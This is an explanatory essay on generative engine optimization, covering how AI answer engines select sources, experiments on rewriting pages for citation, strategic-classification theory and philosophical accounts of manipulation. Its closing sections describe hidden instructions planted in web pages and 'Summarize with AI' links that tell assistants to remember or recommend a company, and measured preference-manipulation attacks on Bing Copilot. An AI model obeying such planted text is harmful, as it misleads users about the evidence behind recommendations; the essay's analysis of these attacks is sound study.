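# When Improving the Sources an AI Cites Becomes Manipulating the AI

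## How an AI answer engine finds and uses its sources

An AI answer engine answers a question by searching the web, selecting a few of the pages it finds and writing a single answer from them, usually with citations. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary search results, work this way, as do the search service Perplexity and ChatGPT when it searches the web. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches documents and a large language model then writes from them instead of relying on what it learned in training.

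Because the answer depends on the pages, anyone who can change the pages can change the answer. A manufacturer of blood-pressure monitors might publish its accuracy tests in a form that is easy to find and quote, which may improve answers about monitors. It might also pay for dozens of reviews from invented customers. Marketers call this work generative engine optimization (GEO), a term that covers both honest and dishonest methods. People disagree about where improving a source becomes manipulating the engine, and about how the companies that run the engines should respond to manipulation.

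Google's chief executive said in his speech *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users (Pichai, 2026). Many of them never chose to use an answer engine, since Google shows the overviews by default. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 54% of people said they had seen an AI-generated answer to one of their searches in the past week.

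### From a question to an answer

Companies do not publish the details of how their AI answer engines respond to a question such as "Which blood-pressure monitor should I buy?", so researchers have studied the process in two ways. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the data that ChatGPT's servers send to the browser while an answer forms, mostly for 80 questions that they asked 20 times each. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a replica of an answer engine that searches 171,003 web documents and lets researchers inspect every stage.

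The engine begins by rewriting the question into search queries, perhaps "best home blood pressure monitor 2026" or "validated upper arm monitor accuracy". In the ChatGPT traces, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 in their fast "Instant" mode never searched for the user's exact words and usually issued only one query. When the question was in Chinese, they searched only in English in more than two thirds of the runs. The slower GPT-5.4 Thinking issued nearly twelve queries per answer, over about three rounds. It narrowed the search as it went, restricting 25% of its first-round queries and 55% of later ones to a particular website.

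Retrieval then collects candidate pages from an index of the web. The replica uses BM25, a long-established formula that scores a text by how often the query's words occur in it, giving rare words more weight and correcting for length. Kim and colleagues cut each page into passages and score the query separately against the passage and against the page's title, description, headings and machine-readable data. The replica merges these rankings by giving a passage 1/(κ + r) for each element that ranks r-th, where κ is a constant, and adding the results. With κ at 60, a passage that ranks third on its text and tenth on its title scores 1/63 + 1/70, or 0.030, while one that ranks first on its text but fiftieth on its title scores 1/61 + 1/110, or 0.025. A good page with an uninformative title can therefore be outranked before any language model has read it.

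In the replica, the hundred best candidates go to a reranker, a slower component that scores each passage's relevance by processing it together with the query. Only the ten highest-scoring passages then go to the language model.

The language model writes the answer from what remains and attaches citations. ChatGPT's searches returned an average of 19 to 74 main candidates per answer, depending on the model, and its answers cited about six to eight pages. Jiang and colleagues found that excerpts from cited pages tended to be longer. About 17% of them had at least 500 characters, compared with less than 2% of excerpts from uncited pages. Longer excerpts may give the model more information to use, although length could also reflect the type of source or its position in the results.

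### What a small change can do at the cut

Suppose an engine retrieves six pages for the blood-pressure question, but its model reads only the top four. Monitors A and B are rival products, and the scores are fictitious. For simplicity, the model recommends the monitor favored by more of the four pages it reads.

| Page | Favors | Score before | Score after the shop edits its page |
|---|---|---|---|
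| Hospital guide | neither | 0.91 (read) | 0.91 (read) |
| Consumer magazine test | A | 0.86 (read) | 0.86 (read) |
| Forum thread | B | 0.82 (read) | 0.82 (read) |
| Nurse's blog | A | 0.74 (read) | 0.74 (cut) |
| Online shop's comparison | B | 0.73 (cut) | 0.75 (read) |
| Pharmacy page | A | 0.70 (cut) | 0.70 (cut) |

Before the edit, the model reads two pages in favor of A and one in favor of B, and recommends A. The edit raises the shop page's score by 0.02, which pushes the nurse's blog below the cutoff. The model now reads two pages in favor of B and one in favor of A, so it recommends B. Across all six pages, A still leads by three to two, and neither monitor has changed. The extra 0.02 could have come from adding the cuff sizes that buyers need or from repeating likely search phrases.

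A language model weighs its sources less mechanically than this, but the cutoff is real. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the cutoff lets slight changes in retrieval scores cause abrupt jumps in a product's visibility, and that in a widely used engine such a jump reaches many people at once. In Kim and colleagues' replica, after a language model had rewritten pages to make them more visible, 5.8% of the target pages slipped from tenth place to eleventh, where the model could no longer see them. Live engines may follow rank less strictly. In ChatGPT, candidates beyond fifteenth place still had citation rates of 24% with GPT-5.3 and 19% with GPT-5.5, so its selection does not simply follow the order of the results.

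### Same question, different sources

Whether an answer engine cites a page can also depend on how the user phrases the question. Wen and colleagues tested this with 30 questions about products, travel, health, technology, finance and food, pairing each with a paraphrase that differed in about 13% of its words on average. They report results for seven OpenAI and Gemini models, comparing the domains (websites such as reddit.com) that the two answers cited. They measure the difference with the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of all cited domains that appear in both answers. If each answer cites four domains and two appear in both, the distance is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67.

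For all 30 pairs, each of the three Gemini models cited different sets of domains in its two answers. Gemini-3-flash had a mean distance of 0.869, which is close to no overlap. GPT-5.4 changed its citations on 25 pairs, with a mean distance of 0.686. GPT-4o changed its citations on only four pairs, and its mean distance of 0.133 implies that the two answers in each of those pairs had no domain in common. This pattern would also arise if GPT-4o seldom cited anything, so it may not show that the model's citations are stable.

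The test has no control that repeats the same wording, which is a serious gap because answer engines' citations vary considerably even when the query stays the same. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports that the overlap in cited domains between repeated runs of an identical query is roughly 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity, which corresponds to distances of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Two of the three Gemini models in the paraphrase test scored 0.68 and 0.70, no more than repetition alone might produce. Gemini-3-flash scored well above that baseline, though a comparison across two separate studies is rough.

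Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. They found that AI Overviews changed more than ordinary Google results, both when the same query was repeated and when it was slightly edited. The sources also change over time. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of GEO research, cites an audit in which the source pages for AI Overviews overlapped by 18% across two months, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results.

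It is less clear how much of this reaches the user. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on the discussion site Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources but produced similarly worded answers. Wen and colleagues measured citations, not recommendations, so their test cannot show whether rewording a question would have led the engine to recommend a different monitor. The instability still gives publishers a reason to have many pages online. Jiang and colleagues found that repeated runs often retrieved different pages from the same websites, and that candidates that appeared in more runs were also more likely to be cited.

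### Why one answer is harder to inspect than a list

An ordinary search engine returns a ranked list and leaves the reader to compare the sources, such as a hospital's page, a magazine's and a shop's. An answer engine compares them first and presents its links with a conclusion. In the sample that Grossman and colleagues collected, AI Overviews had about as many sources (9.2 on average) as the first page of Google results (8.8), but on average only 18% of the sources that appeared in either set appeared in both.

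Wen and colleagues call this a loss of contestability, meaning people's ability to understand and challenge how a system selected its recommendations. Someone who reads that Monitor B is the best choice can check whether the citations support the claim, but cannot see that the nurse's blog missed the cutoff by 0.01. Asking the engine to justify its recommendation does not help much, since the same pipeline produces the justification.

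A searcher can scroll down to see lower-ranked results, but an answer engine that shows only its chosen sources gives the user no equivalent. In the example above, the nurse's blog would still appear in fifth place on a search page. This difference weakens the objection, which Wen and colleagues consider, that citations already make an AI answer about as contestable as a page of search results. The objection still has some merit, since search engines do not explain their rankings either, and Grossman and colleagues cite research in which more than 97% of clicks went to the first page of results.

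Many users do not check the sources an AI answer gives them. In the Reuters Institute survey, only a third of those who had seen AI answers said they consistently clicked through to the links, and 28% said they rarely or never did. People who use chatbots for news may be more careful. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, describes a 2026 survey in which 42% of such users said they always or often clicked through. Both surveys rely on people's own reports of their behavior.

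### How outside text reaches the answer

Disputes about GEO mostly concern text that the engine retrieves at answer time and uses as evidence. This text can influence answers as soon as it enters the search index, and the engine may cite it. Its influence through retrieval ends when the page changes or drops out of the index.

A model's answers also depend on text it was trained on before anyone asked a question. That text continues to influence answers until the company retrains or replaces the model. Engines sometimes answer from training alone. Grossman and colleagues set aside 56 AI Overviews that came without sources, including the reply to a request for the letters of the English alphabet. Such answers give readers no cited page to check, and a publisher who corrects an old error online cannot be sure the correction will reach a model already trained on the error.

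A page can also contain instructions to the model that human visitors do not see, for example to always recommend a certain brand. The engine may retrieve these instructions the same way it retrieves any other text, but they work as a command and give the model no information about the product, so they are a useful test case for any definition of manipulation. Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report of a related trick, in which "Summarize with AI" links contained hidden prompts meant to steer assistants toward particular companies.

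### Who wants what, and where GEO came from

Wen and colleagues use an example about office chairs to show what each party wants, and the blood-pressure question involves the same parties. The user wants neutral advice. The company that runs the engine wants to give a helpful answer. The publisher, here a manufacturer or a shop, wants its product in that answer and may pay an agency to get it there.

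In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) proposed GEO, and gave it its name, as a way for website owners and other content creators to increase their visibility in the answers. They called these creators the "third stakeholder", after users and developers, and warned that answer engines would reduce visits to creators' sites by making it unnecessary to open their pages. They formally defined a GEO method as a function that takes the text of a page and returns a modified version, and it has to work without knowledge of the engine's internal design.

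A page cited in a written answer has no simple rank, so Aggarwal and colleagues also needed a new definition of visibility. Their basic measure is the share of the answer's words that are in sentences citing the page. If 50 words of a 200-word answer are in sentences that cite the magazine's test, the magazine's visibility is 0.25. When several sources support one sentence, the measure divides its words equally among them. A second version gives more weight to sentences near the top, which people are more likely to read. Aggarwal and colleagues tried nine kinds of rewriting, from adding statistics and quotations to stuffing the page with keywords, and reported gains in visibility of up to 40%.

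Commercial practice has since expanded beyond that definition to include much more than rewriting a client's own page. Wen and colleagues reconstruct the routine from the websites and technical blogs of GEO companies such as Profound and AirOps. The agency uses a language model to generate many versions of the questions customers might ask, produces content to match each one, and distributes it across the client's site and outside platforms such as Reddit. It then queries the engines repeatedly to see what they cite, and adjusts the content. In their model, each piece of content has a "retrieval booster", text that resembles as many phrasings of the question as possible, and a "ranking shifter", text that changes how the answer treats the product once the page has been retrieved. GEO in this wider sense means changing or placing web content so that answer engines cite or repeat it more often.

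Wen and colleagues do not regard this as harmful in itself. They say honest and dishonest practitioners maximize the same thing, but honest ones accept that their content must be true and open to checking.

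## Improving a page and gaming the system that selects it

Source improvement here means a change that makes a page more useful or accurate for its readers, whether or not an engine then cites it more. Gaming means a change that raises a page's chance of selection without making it better for readers. A page can be gamed even if everything on it is true. For example, a shop that compares blood-pressure monitors could spend a week testing the cuffs on volunteers, or an afternoon rewording last year's comparison to match the way people phrase their questions. Either might get the page cited, but only the testing would give readers new information.

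The distinction comes from research on strategic classification, which studies how people respond when an algorithm scores them and they know something about how it works. A student who learns the material because there will be an exam is responding to a score, so much of the early work was too broad in treating any such response as an attack on the algorithm.

### Why the cheaper route wins

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, modeled a person who divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator cannot see the actions, only the features they produce, such as an exam mark or the wording of a web page. Each feature i has the value

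F_i = f_i(α_1i x_1 + α_2i x_2 + …)

where x_1, x_2 and so on are the hours spent on each action, α_ji is what an hour of action j contributes to feature i, and f_i is a function that rises with effort, perhaps with diminishing returns. The evaluator turns the features into a score, and the person spends the hours in whatever way makes that score highest.

Suppose a publisher has ten hours to spend on its page about monitors. An hour of testing the products adds 2 points to the page's value to readers and 2 points to the score the engine gives it. An hour of polishing the wording adds 3 points to the score and nothing to the value. The numbers are invented, and each hour adds as much as the last.

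| How the publisher spends ten hours | Gain in value to readers | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| All on testing | 20 | 20 |
| Five on each | 10 | 25 |
| All on polishing | 0 | 30 |

A publisher that cares only about selection does no testing, even though testing would raise its score. Forty minutes of polishing raises the score as much as an hour of testing, so the publisher saves twenty minutes for each hour of testing it replaces with polishing. Rewarding high scores more generously would not lead it to test, because that would make polishing more attractive too.

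Scoring a second feature might make testing the better use of a publisher's time. Suppose the engine scores the page's wording and its measurements separately and adds the two. An hour of testing raises each score by 2 points, since someone who has used the monitors can describe them more precisely and has readings to report. An hour of polishing raises only the wording score, by 3, and an hour of copying figures from manufacturers' brochures raises only the measurements score, also by 3. Testing raises either score more slowly than the shortcut does, but ten hours of testing add 40 points in total, while ten hours of shortcuts add 30, however the publisher divides them. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the same rates for a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. They also describe a restaurant on a review site that counts both ratings and visits. The owner can buy fake reviews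 or fake visits, but improving the restaurant raises both ratings and visits.

This remedy fails if shortcuts can match the results of testing in less time. To match an hour of testing, the publisher needs 2/3 of an hour of polishing and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in all, so testing is faster. If software raised each shortcut to 5 points an hour, the shortcuts would take 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of an hour, and no weighting of the two features would give the publisher a reason to do any testing. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this for every scoring rule under which better features never lower the score. They also prove that when some such rule can induce the effort an evaluator wants, a simple weighted sum can too. The limit matters for answer engines because language models have made polishing take very little effort.

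Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that keeping the scoring rule secret offers little protection, because outsiders learn about the rule by watching its decisions. GEO agencies already study AI systems this way, but publishers still know far less about the rule than the model assumes. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who only partly understand how the algorithm scores them, and *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes the field as still far from applicable in real social settings. The ten-hour example shows how an incentive can go wrong, but it can't be used to predict how a particular publisher will behave.

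### The causal test

Kleinberg and Raghavan let the evaluator decide which kinds of effort are worthwhile. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use cause and effect to distinguish improvement from gaming. Changing a feature counts as improvement if that feature causes the quality the evaluator cares about, because the quality then rises along with the score. If the feature is only correlated with that quality, changing it raises the score alone and counts as gaming.

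Their example is a software company that counts job applicants' contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better programmers, or better programmers may contribute more. The applicants' records could look the same either way, but starting to contribute would make someone more skilled only in the first case.

Web pages full of statistics may have been better than average because careful writers had statistics to report. An AI search engine that learned to favor numbers would choose good pages until publishers started adding numbers to win citations. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy measure stops being useful once people treat it as a goal.

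In the formal version, a person with features x chooses the change a that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x), the score after the change minus the cost of making it. Miller and colleagues then define the improvement that a scoring rule f brings about as

I(f) = average quality after everyone has responded to f − average quality before.

If I(f) is positive, the rule incentivizes improvement; otherwise, it incentivizes gaming. This classifies the rule, whereas disputes about GEO usually concern a particular edit. One can apply the idea to a single edit by comparing the page's value to readers and its chance of selection with and without the edit.

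An engine can use some features that are only symptoms of quality. Bookmarks do not make a page accurate, but if faking them is harder than writing a page that people want to keep, an engine that counts them will still encourage better pages. Miller and colleagues show this in a small model where the score depends only on a consequence of quality, yet people improve because that is the easier way to raise their score.

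Their main theorem shows that a procedure that could always find a rule that rewards improvement would also reveal which variables cause which, and observation alone generally cannot establish that. A company that runs an answer engine therefore cannot work out which features to reward just from records of the pages people liked in the past. It also needs experiments, or some other knowledge of what makes a page good.

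### What rewriting does to visibility

Experiments on GEO have mostly measured one of the two differences, the effect on selection. Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results for each query and had it write an answer with citations. They then chose one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it and generated the answer again. With five pages, the average share of an answer is about 20%. Across 1,000 test queries, adding quotations raised the rewritten page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. This result is the main source of the "up to 40%" figure. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* criticizes people for often presenting that figure as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT.

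*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of edit on the same benchmark with two newer models. The table gives the rewritten page's percentage share of the answer, with more weight on text near the beginning.

| Edit | Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Sourirajan and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | Sourirajan and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
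| Keyword stuffing | 17.7 | 20.5 | 21.7 |
| More fluent wording | 24.7 | 21.9 | 21.4 |
| Citations | 24.6 | 21.7 | 21.4 |
| Quotations | 27.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Statistics | 25.2 | 23.1 | 22.4 |

The edits still helped, but the relative gain from quotations was only about 10% with gpt-oss-120b and 12% with Llama. Keyword stuffing, which had reduced visibility with GPT-3.5, increased it with Llama. The newer study used different rewriting prompts, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference.

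All of these figures are for pages the engine has already found. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested 200 queries on Perplexity, where quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%. But they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how much earlier an answer cites a page after the page is rewritten. Its more than 1,900 queries cover product recommendations for retail goods, video games and books, and questions about news, debates and general web topics. With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a statistically significant gain, all in retail or video games. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did. The most successful method, adding a summary at the top of the page to guide the model, moved retail pages up by 0.36 places on average. Putting a page first among the documents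 the model read moved it up by 2.77 places.

Puerto and colleagues argue that Aggarwal and colleagues' earlier results agree with theirs, because the scores generally fell once the measure took position into account. The published figures do not support this, since quotations, statistics, citations and fluent wording all raised the position-adjusted share. A simpler explanation is that the two studies measured different outcomes, as *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* also argues. A page can fill more of an answer without appearing earlier in it. The survey also describes an experiment with six models and 252,000 trials, in which a page's relevance and position most influenced whether the model cited it first. Explicit prices and recent dates also helped, while formatting alone had little effect.

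Kim and colleagues used their replica of a full engine to test whether rewritten pages still get through the search itself. On average across ten methods, rewriting the body text reduced the share of pages in the top 20 at retrieval by 9%, the share in the reranker's top ten by 16% and the share that the answer cited by 6%. Some rewrites replaced everyday words with rare ones, such as "alimentary routines" for "eating", and no longer matched what people search for. Shopping was the only subject area in which every method made citation less likely.

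The design partly explains these losses. Every page started in the reranker's top ten, so edits could only push pages out. The replica's retrieval also depends on matching words. With a retriever that compares meanings, the average loss at that stage was only 2%. Editing titles, headings and other structural elements instead put 22% more pages in the retrieval top 20, although citations rose by only 2%.

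Different kinds of text also did well at different stages. When three language models rewrote the same pages, Llama-3.3-70B produced short versions full of keywords. These ranked first 42.2% of the time at retrieval, but only 13.0% after reranking and 7.0% in the final answer. Kim and colleagues found that they often mentioned the query's terms without answering the question. This resembles the two-feature example, where a shortcut raises one feature but not the other. GPT-5-mini's versions won most often in the final answer, which GPT-5-mini itself wrote, so a bias toward its own style may have helped. But they also led after reranking, when a different model scored them.

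### When everyone optimizes

Most of these experiments edited one page and left competing pages unchanged. Puerto and colleagues instead varied how many of up to ten competing pages used the same method. In retail and video games, where the best methods had worked, the average gain per page fell steadily as more pages adopted them and approached zero when every page used them.

This is partly arithmetic. If five pages share an answer, their shares average 20% whatever changes their owners make, and reordering the citations can't move every page forward.

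Individual pages can still gain or lose. Aggarwal and colleagues also ran a test in which they edited all five pages, although Puerto and colleagues describe the earlier study as limited to a single optimizing page. When every page added citations, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility, while the top-ranked page lost 30.3%. Adding quotations or statistics had similar effects. Aggarwal and colleagues welcomed this as a way for small publishers to compete with large companies, which find it easier to attract the links that search engines count. The shift may correct an unfair advantage if the top page ranked first simply because it had more links. But if that page was the most reliable of the five, readers now get an answer that relies less on the best source. The experiment did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show which happened.

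Competition also gives publishers a reason to look for edits that their rivals have missed. Sourirajan and colleagues automated this search. They defined 15 editing methods, which allow 32,768 combinations. They tried up to 50 combinations for each set of pages and trained a small language model on the results. The model reads the competing pages and recommends a combination for the page it is meant to promote. Against unedited rivals, its choices raised that page's share from 20.0% to 32.6% with gpt-oss-120b. Its performance declined as more rivals optimized their pages, but more slowly than that of the other methods tested.

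The optimizer was trained only to increase visibility, so whether it improves pages depends on which edits increase visibility. With gpt-oss-120b, making a page more concise raised its share to 23.4%, while presenting a more balanced view lowered it slightly, to 19.4%.

Readers may still benefit when competition cancels the publishers' gains. Suppose five publishers each have ten hours, at the rates in the first table. Their relative positions stay the same whether they all polish their pages or all test their products. Polishing gains each publisher 30 points but gives readers nothing, while testing makes every page worth 20 points more to its readers. But a publisher who switches from testing to polishing pulls 10 points ahead of the others.

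### Edits that do both

Some edits come close to pure gaming. One of Aggarwal and colleagues' examples is a page about whether the Jacksonville Jaguars, an American football team, ever reached the Super Bowl. The page was rewritten more emphatically to describe the team's four divisional titles as "an impressive feat", and its visibility rose by 89.1%, but readers learned nothing more about the answer. This gain was unusually large, since an authoritative tone raised the average share only from 19.3% to 21.3%.

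Adding true statistics is different, because it can help the reader as well as the page's ranking. Suppose the shop writes that, in its own test of 40 people, a monitor's readings differed from a nurse's by 3 mmHg on average. If the test took place, the sentence is an improvement, even if the shop added it only to attract citations, since motive plays no part in the causal test. If the shop invented the test, the same sentence may raise the page's score just as much while misinforming readers.

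The GEO experiments cannot distinguish between these cases. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* notes that the original study had no strong check that added statistics and references were true. In one of the original study's examples, a page about robots and work gained 65.5% in visibility after the rewrite added an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement". The study measured the gain from including numbers, whether or not they were accurate.

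A real citation helps readers who follow it, but it can also make a page look authoritative to a person or model that never checks it. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies edits partly by the signal they target, so inserting a citation can count as an attempt to strengthen either evidence or authority. For the causal test, the citation's effect matters more than the editor's aim. A citation improves the page if the cited work supports the claim and readers can use it to check that claim.

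Clearer headings usually help both readers and engines. One rewrite in Kim and colleagues' replica changed the title "Panel Clarifies Advice" to "IOM Panel Clarifies Vitamin D Guidance", so anyone can see what the page is about. Machine-readable product data is harder to classify because human visitors never see it. Adding it doesn't make the page more useful but may raise its chance of selection, so under a literal reading of the definition it is gaming. Yet accurate data can help an engine find the page for people who need it. Whether adding it is gaming depends on whether "quality" means the quality of the page or of the answer.

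The two can also move in opposite directions. In the earlier example of six pages, adding cuff sizes would have improved the shop's page, but it would also have made the engine switch to the monitor that fewer pages favored.

The causal test also sets no threshold for how much a page must improve, so a slight improvement that greatly increases its visibility still counts as improvement. When an edit has separable parts, such as a new measurement and a more emphatic tone, judging each part is more informative than giving the whole edit one label.

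### What the causal test leaves out

Someone also has to decide what counts as quality. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "good" and "bad" usually mean good or bad for whoever operates the system. They cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control over an algorithm that judges them. A small publisher might make the same argument about a ranking that undervalues its work.

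The causal test has a more serious gap when one publisher controls many pages. Suppose the manufacturer of Monitor B publishes 40 pages on 40 websites, each answering a different question about the product. Every page is accurate and would help someone, so every page passes the test. But if eight of the ten pages the engine's model reads come from the manufacturer, one company supplies most of the evidence. The test cannot detect this because it compares each page only with its own earlier version. The models behind the test have the same limitation, since each person in them submits one set of features for scoring, under one name.

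The test also misses concealed authorship, for a similar reason. Suppose a nurse writes an accurate and useful review of a monitor, and the manufacturer has secretly paid her to do it. An unpaid nurse could have published the same words, and any edit to them would have the same effect. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* therefore counts optimization as legitimate only if the page discloses its commercial intent and contains no hidden instructions to the model, as well as having accurate facts and verifiable evidence.

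## What makes influence on an AI's answer manipulative

The secretly paid nurse passes the causal test, but many people would still say the manufacturer manipulated anyone who relied on her review. Manipulation here means influence that works by misleading an engine or its users about what the evidence is. Everything the nurse's readers believe about the monitor may be true, but they mistake a paid opinion for an unpaid one.

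That definition is one of several, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The choice of definition affects which web pages count as manipulative.

### Four accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most theories by whether they describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The view that manipulation is hidden influence belongs to the first group, but it has become prominent enough to need separate treatment.

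The clearest example of bypassing reason is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which a message too brief to notice makes people buy a soft drink without considering whether they want one. Defining manipulation as literally bypassing reason is too narrow, because it would exclude guilt trips, since someone who gives in to one still thinks about what to do. A looser definition that counts every non-rational influence is too broad. It would include dressing well for a job interview, which gives an employer little evidence of what the candidate is like day to day but would be odd to call manipulation.

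*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what had affected the decision. A manipulator can lie, but can also use true information, as when a seller mentions other buyers to exploit people's tendency to conform. Susser and colleagues do not regard nutrition labels as manipulative, because labels help people reflect. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly is manipulative, though perhaps justifiably so.

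The usual objection is that some manipulation is obvious, as when a teenager nags a parent for a phone. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty are usually trying, and failing, to hide their strategy. They argue that once the target sees what is going on, the influence becomes one more thing to take into account.

The trickery account focuses on what the manipulator puts into the target's mind. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and that manipulators try to make them fall short of it. A false belief falls short, and so does paying too much attention to something of little relevance. A page containing only true statements could therefore manipulate readers if it made them choose a blood-pressure monitor for the color of its display. Supporters of this account disagree about whose standard applies.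 Noggle and Claudia Mills hold that the manipulator must regard the belief or reason as faulty, while Jason Hanna holds that it must actually be faulty. A manufacturer that sincerely but wrongly believes its monitor is the most accurate might be a manipulator on Hanna's view but not on Noggle's.

The pressure account explains nagging and emotional blackmail, which the trickery account explains poorly. In one standard example, a patient agrees to take a drug only because refusing would upset the doctor. The pressure account is the least useful for AI models, since a web page has no obvious way to penalize a model for ignoring it. Noggle's more recent theory unites pressure and trickery by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake. Pressure leads people to act against their better judgment, while trickery gives them a faulty belief or another faulty state of mind.

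Some philosophers doubt that any definition can cover all these cases. Shlomo Cohen identifies manipulation by its resemblance to clear examples and draws no sharp boundary around it. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than finding the feature that prompted the accusation and asking whether it is a problem. Her suggestion suits disputes about GEO because people object to different features of a page.

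### Who the victim is

A publisher writes text for a model, and a person reads the model's answer. The philosopher Joel Rudinow described a case with a similar chain, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and requests his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. The man deceives only the officer, but he also maneuvers the psychiatrist by exploiting the rules she works under.

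With an answer engine, the gaming usually happens before anyone forms a false belief. A reranker is like the admission rule because it responds to certain features of a page regardless of why they are there. The user who reads that reviewers prefer Monitor B is in the same position as the officer.

Whether the model is also a victim depends on whether it has beliefs or reasons of its own and whether subverting them matters morally. The theories above were not designed to answer that question. Susser and colleagues limit theirs to the decisions of individual people and set aside the manipulation of institutions and systems. But a page can mislead an engine in a weaker sense, by causing it to treat text as evidence for a claim that the text does not support. A hidden command does this if the engine responds as though it had found a reason to prefer the product.

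Even if a model cannot be a victim of manipulation, it may still be the means of manipulating someone. In *Othello*, Iago uses a handkerchief to manipulate Othello into suspecting his wife. A publisher could similarly use a model to manipulate the model's users. If the publisher exploits the model's tendency to favor certain phrasing but leaves users with a fair picture of the evidence, it has gamed the engine without manipulating anyone. If it hides a command that the engine ignores, it has attempted manipulation and failed.

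Looking only at the model's mistakes would also miss some victims. An engine that takes eight of its ten pages from the manufacturer can correctly report that most of its sources recommend Monitor B, but a user who assumes those sources are independent will still misjudge the evidence.

A publisher can manipulate an engine's answer even when the resulting recommendation is good. Suppose a hidden command makes the engine recommend the monitor that careful tests also found to be the best. The user buys the right product but has been misled about why the engine chose it. Massimo Renzo's theory of manipulation covers such cases, because it includes getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

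Influence on AI agents that shop for a user is harder to classify. If an agent buys Monitor B without showing any comparison, the user may form no belief about the evidence, but the publisher has still diverted a decision that the user delegated. The definition of manipulation therefore has to cover misleading the engine, because one that mentioned only users' beliefs would miss this case.

### Falsehood and changed meaning

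The simplest test is whether the page contains a falsehood. Under this test, invented experiments and fake reviews are manipulative, but so are honest errors. A nurse who misreads a table and reports the wrong accuracy figure has misinformed her readers, but it would be strange to call her manipulative unless she had been reckless about getting it right.

The test also misses manipulation that uses only true statements. A shop could run ten trials of a monitor and publish only the three that went well. Every published number would be correct, but readers would get a false impression of the evidence. The test misses hidden commands too, because an order to recommend a product is neither true nor false.

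One way to test for manipulation is to check whether a rewrite changes the original's meaning. This suits the GEO experiments, where a rewrite could add unsourced claims. But correcting an error also changes a page's meaning, as when a scientist replaces "a cuff that is too small gives low readings" with the true statement that it gives high readings.

A change in wording can be manipulative even if it preserves the meaning. *Responsible Generative Engine Optimization* (Huang, Cheng and Zeng, 2026) proposes a method that searches for small wording changes meant to raise a text's ranking, keep its facts consistent and make readers less likely to perceive an intent to manipulate them. The effect on readers depends on whether their suspicion of the original wording was correct, and calling the method "responsible" does not settle that. Removing an unfair suspicion does them no harm. If the suspicion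 was correct, the new wording is more manipulative by the standard of Susser and colleagues, because its influence is harder to notice.

### Hidden instructions

Many people consider hidden instructions the clearest case of manipulation, and companies already use them. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" links that send a visitor's assistant a request for a summary along with an instruction to remember the company behind the link as a trustworthy source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning", and its security researchers identified more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries.

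These instructions target the assistant's memory, so a successful one could influence answers long after the visitor has left the site. Because they also reach the assistant as part of the user's own request, a model trained to distrust commands in retrieved pages might still obey them, and might later treat a company's praise of itself as the user's preference. The figures count the prompts that Microsoft found, so they do not measure how often an assistant's recommendations changed.

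Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, measured the effect of "preference manipulation attacks", in which text planted in web pages leads a model to favor the attacker's product or reject a competitor's. On their own website, they set up 50 pages about invented products and news outlets, some containing such text, and asked commercial engines to choose among these and real alternatives. Bing Copilot recommended the invented camera in 34.0% of trials without an attack and 59.4% with one, slightly more often than it recommended real cameras from Nikon or Fujifilm (57.9%).

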